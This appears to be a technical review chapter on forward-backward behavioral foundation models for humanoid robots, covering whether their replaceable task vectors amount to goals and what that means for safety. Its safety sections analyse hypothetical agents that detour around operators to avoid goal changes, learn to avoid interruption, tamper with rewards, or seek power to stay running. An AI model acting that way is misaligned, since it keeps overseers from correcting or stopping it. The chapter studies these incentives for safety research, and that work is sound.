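Yang and colleagues tested SONIC and UFO with timed targets, a task neither was built for. SONIC's average posture error was 13 centimetres and UFO's was 14, but their errors rose to 159 and 188 centimetres when position in the room was included. S-BFM's corresponding errors were 9 and 38 centimetres. In this test, training the robot to track its location mattered far more than the choice between FB and motion tracking.

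*CrossBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches to avoid repeating FB training, which takes more than 100 GPU-hours per robot. It keeps the G1's B fixed and adapts the same human clips to the G1 and three other humanoids, so every frame has a matching posture on each robot. A network learns to predict the G1's task vector from another robot's matching posture, which takes less than an hour. Training policies to track motions from these vectors takes about ten more hours. The new robots can then accept rewards, poses and motions, including all 41 rewards in the tests. However, their policies have learned only to follow recorded motions, and without an F of their own they can't estimate how much reward a task vector would earn.

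## Is an agent with a replaceable objective goal-directed?

A G1 robot running *BFM-Zero* was holding its arms outstretched when someone shoved it. It pulled in its arms, took several quick steps, slowed down and opened its arms again. Its task vector described only the pose and never changed. People usually say that a system that behaves like this has a goal. But an operator can replace the vector at any moment, and the robot will then pursue something else just as persistently. Whether the robot has goals of its own depends on what having a goal means.

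### What it means to have a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. He called this the intentional stance. We can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. Their measure asks how much better we can predict a policy π by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random:

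$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_{\beta}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here |A| is the number of available actions. The probability that the model policy π_β assigns to an action rises exponentially with the action's value under U, at a rate set by β. Because β can take any value, the measure also detects agents that pursue U imperfectly.

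Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and always runs to it. The model predicts every move with certainty, so the score is log 1 − log ½ = 0.69. A mouse that runs to the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling U leaves the score unchanged, just as doubling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its moves equally well.

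A stricter account requires an internal representation of the goal that causes the behavior. To test for one, researchers look for a part of the network that encodes the target, change that part, and check whether the agent heads somewhere else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for such representations because behavior alone identifies a goal only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent is optimal and that the observer can design its test environments. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both the behavioral and the representational approach and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

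None of these works deals with successor features, so applying their definitions to FB agents is an inference.

### With and without a task vector

A forward-backward (FB) network can't act without a task vector z, because F and the actor both need one as input. A vector of zeros gives every action the same value, since F·z is then always zero. Before it receives a task, the network has the ability to do many things but no particular goal.

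The measure gives the same answer. Suppose an agent at a junction can only turn left for copper or right for tin. Its prompt names each metal half the time, and the agent always fetches the one named. If U depends only on which metal the agent ends up with, it ranks the two turns the same way whatever the prompt. The best prediction is then fifty-fifty, and the score is 0. If U can also depend on the prompt, we can set it to 1 when the metal matches the prompt and 0 otherwise. This predicts every turn, so the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the goal-directedness of any agent that takes instructions shows fully only if U can depend on the instruction.

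If the prompt always names copper, the agent also scores 0.69 for wanting copper, but a wind-up toy that always turns left would get the same score. To tell them apart, we would have to move the copper and see whether the agent follows it. The shoved robot provides this kind of evidence because it reached the same pose from a situation the prompt didn't mention.

The task vector also fits the stricter account. It represents the objective and causes the behavior, and anyone can change it and watch the result. But its numbers have no meaning on their own, since Zheng and colleagues' argument about rotations implies that the same vector can stand for different tasks in two equally good networks. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes distinguishing between the syntactic and semantic properties of goal representations. In an FB agent, the syntax is a list of numbers, and B determines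 which states those numbers favor.

### A tool or an agent?

A navigation app finds a route to any address, but people don't think it wants to go there. Similarly, an FB network neither chooses its task vector nor has a reason to prefer one vector to another. When BFM-Zero follows a recorded dance, its task vector changes at every step. If each vector were the robot's own goal, the robot would change goals many times a second. It is more natural to say that the operator wants a dance and uses the vectors to get one.

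The opposing argument is that an FB network whose task vector z never changes is equivalent to an ordinary network with one built-in objective. The first layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. A fixed z contributes another constant, so an engineer could add it to the existing ones and remove the input without changing the network's actions in any state. Anyone who calls ordinary reinforcement learning agents goal-directed should therefore say the same of an FB network with its prompt. It makes no difference that the goal came from outside, because designers choose the rewards of ordinary agents too.

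The two arguments differ mainly in what they include in the agent. The first is convincing about the network alone, and the second about the network together with its prompt. This difference matters in practice when another program supplies the vectors. In the Option Keyboard example, someone who mistook the controller's negative weights for the whole system's goal would have thought that the buyer wanted neither metal.

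An agent's behavior doesn't always show which of its aims is the final one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, its measured goal-directedness is at least as high for those variables as for the target. A robot rewarded for raising its wrists, for example, can raise them only by changing its body position, so it will appear at least as directed at body positions as at wrist height.

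### What many goals require an agent to know

A network without a particular goal may still need to know a lot about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained.

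The proof recovers the transition probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30 percent of attempts, and we ask the agent to bet on how often it will open in ten tries. A competent agent bets on "at least three", which has a 62 percent chance, but against "at least four", which has only a 35 percent chance. The point at which it changes its bet reveals that the probability is about 0.3. Richens and colleagues' algorithm similarly offers the agent two incompatible subgoals and infers from its action which one is more likely to succeed. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

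$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Even with δ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.22 at depth 101. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal only at goals for the next step gives no useful bound on the probabilities.

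They also tested a simplified algorithm on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was low and fell roughly as 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state, and shows that the agents need to handle only a smaller range of goals.

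The theorem doesn't apply directly to FB agents, whose objectives are discounted sums of reward. A reward for being in certain states can't require the agent to visit A before B unless the state records whether the agent has already visited A. FB agents also do badly at many distant goals, so there is no guarantee that anyone could recover an accurate model from their policies.

Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and a policy to find the goal. Richens and colleagues instead use a policy and its goals to find the model. Success at many goals is therefore evidence that an agent knows its environment, but it doesn't show that the agent has a goal of its own or that it uses the recovered model to plan.

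Richens and colleagues also use an earlier theorem to conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If two quantities always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which one causes the other. But it needs to know this if the mechanism linking them changes. Similarly, FB agents accept new rewards easily but often fail when the environment changes.

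### Ordinary agents and the goals they learn

An ordinary agent has no separate component for its objective. The reward shapes the network's weights during training and is not used afterward, so knowing the reward is not enough to know what goal the agent learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it has to reach a coin that, during training, was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

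In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. One test for distinguishing this from incompetence compares two explanations of the agent's path, that it comes from an agent pursuing some reward or from a "device", a policy that isn't optimizing anything. In a small grid, the test gave a probability above 0.999 of being an agent to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

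More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins spread over the last 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the failure can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it minimizes the largest shortfall from the best possible result. In grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires.

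A separate objective doesn't remove the ambiguity that causes these failures. Suppose a successor-feature agent has one feature for touching the coin and another for reaching the end wall, and the two always occur together in its training data. A reward of 1 for the coin fits any pair of weights that sum to 1, and minimum-norm regression gives (0.5, 0.5). If someone then moves the coin away from the wall, the agent values reaching the wall as highly as touching the coin. A user who can set the weights directly could choose (1, 0), but the network's predictions for the coin may still be wrong because its training data never showed one feature without the other.

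The network that chooses actions can also choose ones that conflict with the value estimates used to train it. Langosco and colleagues' agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated the value of each state. The critic gave the highest values to states next to the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it instead of stopping next to it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Robot controllers such as BFM-Zero also have a separate actor, so the robot may not take the actions that F·z rates highest, even when F·z is correct.

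Langosco and colleagues had also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, always placing it near the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the goal inside one of these networks. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent for always guessing the cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had several goals and that its surroundings determined which one it pursued.

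Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the preferred action at a key junction in 40 percent of mazes, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing one of 32,768 activations was often enough to send the network to a new place.

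This control was incomplete. Over all the squares of smaller mazes, the average probability of each step toward the chosen square was 0.65 after changing one activation and 0.70 after changing all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either change, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese. Subtracting the pattern associated with cheese made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the pattern had no effect.

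Later work found plans as well as targets in agents' networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Adding learned patterns to the agent's activations could make it plan and follow a longer route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains much of how such a network represents its future moves and builds its plan. These edits change the route but not the goal of getting the boxes onto their squares.

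An FB agent's objective is easier to access than the objectives of these networks. The agent's designers know where the objective enters and can replace all of it at once, whereas Mini and colleagues had to search for the objective in their networks and found only part of it.

### How separate is the objective?

One-step FB separates the objective from the predictions most cleanly, because F doesn't depend on z. In standard FB, changing the objective also changes the predictions, so the network stores something closer to a separate skill for each objective than to one body of knowledge that serves them all.

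Training also limits which objectives the network can represent. Users of BFM-Zero, for example, can choose only among rewards in the span of its 256 learned features. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that some meaningful goals can't be fully expressed as rewards at all.

Training also favors some objectives within this range over others. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* uses a mix of training task vectors chosen to devote more of the network's capacity to meaningful tasks. BFM-Zero gives the ten-second clips that the robot follows worst up to 64 times the sampling weight of those it follows best. Training BFM-Zero only on a different collection of recordings lowered its returns on new rewards. These choices affect which goals the robot can pursue well, but the ability to pursue a goal such as walking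 does not imply a desire to do so.

The terms for human-like movement and for avoiding damage are closer to being the network's own goals, because they apply whatever the user asks for. They matter most when many different behaviors would satisfy the user's reward. In a grid-world experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The optimal policy's goal-directedness score for the true reward fell, because more policies now did well on that reward. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those were rewarded. Similarly, a reward for raising the arms allows many movements, and BFM-Zero raised them in different ways depending on which stored states were sampled. Predicting what the robot will do therefore requires knowing its preference for human-like movement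 as well as the user's reward.

FB systems usually rescale every task vector to the same length, so a user can't override these fixed terms by making the reward larger. Rescaling is harmless if F·z is the whole objective, but once fixed terms are added, the vector's length determines how much the user's reward counts against them. Suppose the agent at the junction has a permanent penalty of 0.3 for turning right. Tin on the right sells for 1 and copper on the left for 0.8. Multiplying both prices by ten should make the agent turn right, since it would earn 9.7 there after the penalty and 8 on the left. But if the agent first rescales the prices to length 1, they become 0.78 and 0.62. Turning right is then worth only 0.48 after the penalty, so the agent still goes left.

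A plain FB network therefore has no particular goal before it receives a task, but this is not entirely true of these robots. Even with task vectors drawn at random, BFM-Zero's training would favor policies that move the robot like a person and keep its joints away from their limits.

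## What replaceable goals mean for safety

The user's goal enters a forward-backward (FB) network as a single vector, so an operator can read it, record it and replace it without retraining. This may make such agents easier to correct and less likely to resist correction. However, a harmful goal is as easy to install as a useful one.

### Reading and replacing the goal

An operator can use the base features to compute the reward that any task vector implies for each stored state, then list the states the agent will value most before letting it act. In the fork world, this check would have exposed the error in the single-metal task, where the fitted reward ranked the centre first although its true reward was 0.

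In 2022, John Wentworth proposed a way to get similar control over AI systems that weren't designed for it. His post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, assumes that a trained system contains internal concepts that correspond to human ones and a general search process that looks for ways to reach any target it is given. Researchers would find the concept they want, such as the user's intention, and set it as the target of the search. If this worked, the goal that training had produced would no longer matter. People would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence. The post includes no experiments.

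A commenter objected that efficient search relies on shortcuts specific to its goal. The chess program Stockfish judges positions by how likely they are to lead to a win. If it had to maximize its number of pawns instead, those judgments and its endgame tables would be of little use. Wentworth answered a similar objection by noting that some shortcuts, such as straight-line distance in a maze, depend only on the environment.

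FB avoids this problem because F takes z as an input, so F makes separate predictions for each new vector. But those predictions are good only if training covered similar vectors. One-step FB, whose F doesn't depend on z, is closer to Wentworth's picture of knowledge that can be used for any goal.

People may also be able to read a vector without knowing what it means, because learned features need not match any human concept. The post *the pointer resolution problem* raises this difficulty for Wentworth's proposal, because a network's concepts for the things people care about, if it has them, could be very fuzzy. Listing the most valued states helps only if the data include the states that matter. If no stored state shows a person in the robot's path, the list can't show what the vector implies about running into one. People can use a log of vectors to see when someone changed the goal,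 but they can't tell from the log whether the original goal was right.

The tests on real robots didn't examine whether a person could recognize a harmful vector before the robot acted on it.

### Does the agent have a reason to keep its goal?

An agent that plans ahead may have a reason to resist correction, because if someone replaces its goal, its later actions will serve the new goal and probably achieve less of the old one. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets authorized people change its goal or shut it down.

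Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for copper. A two-step route to the copper passes an operator, who switches the agent's task to tin half the time. A four-step detour avoids the operator. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that expects to keep its task values the short route at 0.9 and the detour at 0.73, so it takes the short route and the operator can correct it. An agent that accounts for the possible switch values the short route at 0.45 and takes the detour.

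In FB training, the target for F(s, a, z) takes the next action and every later one from π_z, with the same z. Each prediction therefore describes a future in which z never changes, so avoiding a change has no value.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzed this difference in a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also change its rewards by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximizes whatever reward it receives makes both objects valuable and collects both. If the agent instead plans with its current reward function and foresees changes to it, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans with its current reward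 function but ignores future changes, it doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

An FB agent resembles the one that ignores future changes. This comparison is an inference, since Everitt and colleagues reason from causal diagrams of idealized agents and don't discuss FB. They also assume that the reward function can't affect the environment directly and that rewards depend only on the environment's state. A robot that displays its current task on a screen could violate the first assumption, because people may react to what they read.

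An agent with no reason to keep its vector also has no reason to protect it from an intruder or to seek correction. Everitt and colleagues describe another design, in which the agent tries to infer the reward the user intends, using the user's feedback as evidence. In the grid world, that agent would visit the user as soon as possible, whereas an FB agent would pass the user only if they happened to be on its way. But an agent looking for evidence might go too far, for example by forcibly interrogating the user.

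Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, designs goals that lead an agent to accept updates. The agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent updates without giving up any reward, and acts to maximize that prediction without looking further ahead. It therefore gains nothing by actually preventing an update. Hudson found that such goals produced corrigible behavior in grid worlds and in language models prompted with them.

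### Interruptions in the training data

The case for FB's indifference depends on how training uses its data. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied the related problem of an operator who sometimes has to stop an agent. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its operators consider the outside job more important.

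"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of a feature of the environment. It proves that Q-learning still learns the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent, because the training target uses the highest-valued next action, whatever the agent actually did. Sarsa, a form of temporal-difference learning that uses the action the agent actually took next, can learn to avoid interruptions unless its target instead uses an action from the agent's own uninterrupted policy. The proofs assume a finite environment and interruptions that leave the agent enough chances to explore.

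Standard FB also takes the next action from the policy it is evaluating, so goal switches in its data do no harm by themselves. One-step FB takes the next action from the data. If the data came from an agent that pursued copper but often received the tin task when it passed the operator, one-step FB would learn that the short route leads to copper only half the time, and would therefore take the detour.

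Standard FB has the same problem if interruptions change the recorded transitions. When an operator carries a robot away or cuts its power, the data contain an ordinary transition to a state where the robot collects no reward, and F learns to predict this. The agent then has a reason to avoid the operator on a task with positive rewards, and to seek the operator out if every step has a negative reward. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes is likely to bias learning too.

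A controller that chooses the task vectors can bring back the incentive to resist. In the Option Keyboard, the controller learns to choose vectors that earn it a reward of its own. Suppose operators override its choices whenever the robot comes near them, and this lowers its reward. A controller that learns the way Sarsa does could then learn to keep the robot away from the operators. The network below it would accept any vector, including those that steer the robot away. These conclusions follow from the learning rules, and the humanoid experiments didn't test them.

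### Fast pursuit of a wrong goal

Someone who wants to misuse an ordinary robot controller may have to retrain it, but an FB controller needs only a new vector. Unintentional mistakes in specifying the goal take effect just as quickly. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that zero-shot methods treat the inferred reward as fully known. The agent may therefore go where that reward is highest and stay there, even if the estimate came from a few unrepresentative samples.

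Some side effects are likely under many different goals, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified game in which Pac-Man either dies at once or survives to eat a cherry or an apple. Surviving is best in four of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

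Their theorem extends this counting to any decision rule that depends on a parameter θ, such as a reward function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. Suppose that for every θ that makes the agent favor A, there are n rearrangements of θ that make it favor B, and that two different starting points never lead to the same rearrangement. Then, among all the rearranged versions of any θ,

$$\#\{\text{versions favoring }B\}\ \ge\ n\cdot\#\{\text{versions favoring }A\}$$

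To prove this, suppose k versions favor A. Each yields n versions that favor B, and no two of these are the same, so at least nk versions favor B. In Pac-Man, n is 2, because we can swap death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's. The agent only has to respond to changes in θ, even if it doesn't choose optimally.

In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, θ is a list of weights for the items in a video game inventory, the same form as the reward weights w. If an agent stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping the two weights sends it to other rooms for the sword. This works only if the agent can learn to reach those rooms. A deep Q-network never gets out of the first room, so no choice of weights can send it to another. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable training methods to produce stronger tendencies to stay alive and keep options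 open.

An FB agent is redirectable by design, so the argument should apply to it as its range of skills grows. Its indifference to being given a new vector wouldn't help. If the agent's data include shutdowns, being switched off is one of many outcomes, and most ways of assigning reward to those outcomes make another one better.

However, the theorem counts rearrangements of a reward, while people choose tasks for particular reasons, and those tasks may not be typical. It also compares sets of outcomes rather than the number of options an action leaves open. In the fork world, going forward keeps copper, tin and the mixture available, while going left or right at S commits the agent to one metal. If we assign 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six ways, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent goes forward only in the two cases where the mixture is worth 10. In the other four, it can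 get the best outcome sooner by turning at S.

Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. The results don't cover agents that nobody can redirect, and are less worrying for agents that people can redirect only among immediate actions. Turner and Tadepalli don't yet see how to apply the theorem to environments with infinitely many, partly hidden states, such as those a real robot faces. They prove their mathematical results but describe extending them to advanced real-world agents as speculation.

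### Putting a price on risk

Separating predictions from weights has also led to safety methods that researchers have tested in simulation. Ordinary successor features can't tell a certain unit of copper from an even chance of two. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, also store a matrix Σ, which records how much the feature totals vary and whether they vary together. The agent then values an action at

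$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w+\frac{\beta}{2}\,w^{\top}\Sigma^{\pi}(s,a)\,w$$

where a negative β makes it avoid risk. With β = −1 and copper at a price of 1, the certain unit is worth 1 and the gamble 0.5. If the price doubles, the certain unit is worth 2 and the gamble 0, because the penalty grows with the square of the price. The agent can make both calculations without new experience.

The guarantee for generalized policy improvement (GPI) also holds for risk-averse objectives, provided that the agent accounts for risk when it evaluates its stored policies. In a small grid with traps, the agent had the best risk-averse policy for each of two earlier tasks, but it found the best risk-averse route for a new task only when it also accounted for risk in comparing those policies.

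Gimelfarb and colleagues then added traps to the four-room world. Their agent earned less reward than one with ordinary successor features because it gave up objects in dangerous places. Over 128 tasks, it failed less and less often, while the ordinary agent failed slightly more often. On a simulated robot arm, they placed risky regions around some of the targets, mostly ones the agent had never trained on. The risk-averse arm usually hovered as close to the target as it could without entering the risky region, and it failed considerably less often on the test targets.

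The researchers ignored correlations between features for the arm. The penalty also treats unexpectedly good results as risk. It doesn't directly control the worst few percent of outcomes, though Wiltzer and colleagues' method can evaluate them.

### Limits on danger

A designer may prefer to limit danger specifically rather than penalize all variation. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the task's reward separate from its safety constraints. Its version of GPI turns a constraint into a penalty of λ for each unit of danger, and the method estimates the right λ for each new task.

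Suppose the agent at the fork has stored the policies for copper, tin and the mixture. Both metals sell for 1, but each unit of tin now counts as a unit of danger. If λ is the penalty per unit of danger, tin's effective price is 1 − λ, and the mixture is worth 0.72 × (2 − λ) at the start. When λ exceeds 0.61, the mixture is worth less than copper alone, which is worth 1, so the agent takes only copper. In simulated tests, Feng and colleagues found that their agents visited unsafe states less often and outperformed earlier methods when safety was taken into account. A limit on expected danger still allows occasional accidents.

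Changing an agent's safety limits after training may require more than new weights. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) compares three ways of adapting to new costs. The first changes only the cost weights, the second also retrains the penalty for danger, and the third trains the whole model for another 100,000 steps. Training the whole model is generally necessary if the policy has to change a lot, because states that were once irrelevant may now matter and the agent may have learned little about them.

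### Learning the weights from behavior

People may find it easier to show what they want than to write down weights. *Basis for Intentions* (2022) uses w to represent a possible goal and infers it from demonstrations, assuming that actions become exponentially more likely as their reward rises. *PsiPhi-Learning* (2021) learns successor features from demonstrations without rewards, then uses them in GPI to speed up the agent's own learning.

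An agent that only has to imitate can do without w. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) trains the agent to match the demonstrator's successor features. If ψ_E lists the demonstrator's expected feature totals and ψ_π the agent's, then for any reward in the linear span,

$$|\psi_E\cdot w-\psi_{\pi}\cdot w|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\psi_E-\psi_{\pi}\rVert$$

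So if the totals match exactly, the agent earns as much as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's weights were.

This fails when the agent has to act in a situation the demonstrations don't cover. A demonstrator who goes left at the fork may value tin a fifth as much as copper, or may want to avoid it. Both explanations fit, because going left is best whenever tin is worth less than a quarter as much as copper. But a new route that offers 0.95 units of copper and 1 of tin is worth 1.15 under weights (1, 0.2) and −0.05 under weights (1, −1).

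*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which studies agents that exploit errors in their reward, also uses rewards that are weighted sums of features. With such rewards, an agent needs little computation to compare its options under the worst plausible weights. At the new route, an agent that did this would stay with copper alone, which is worth 1 under either explanation. This protects only against errors in the weights. If no feature records whether a robot has broken something, no choice of weights will make it careful about breaking things.
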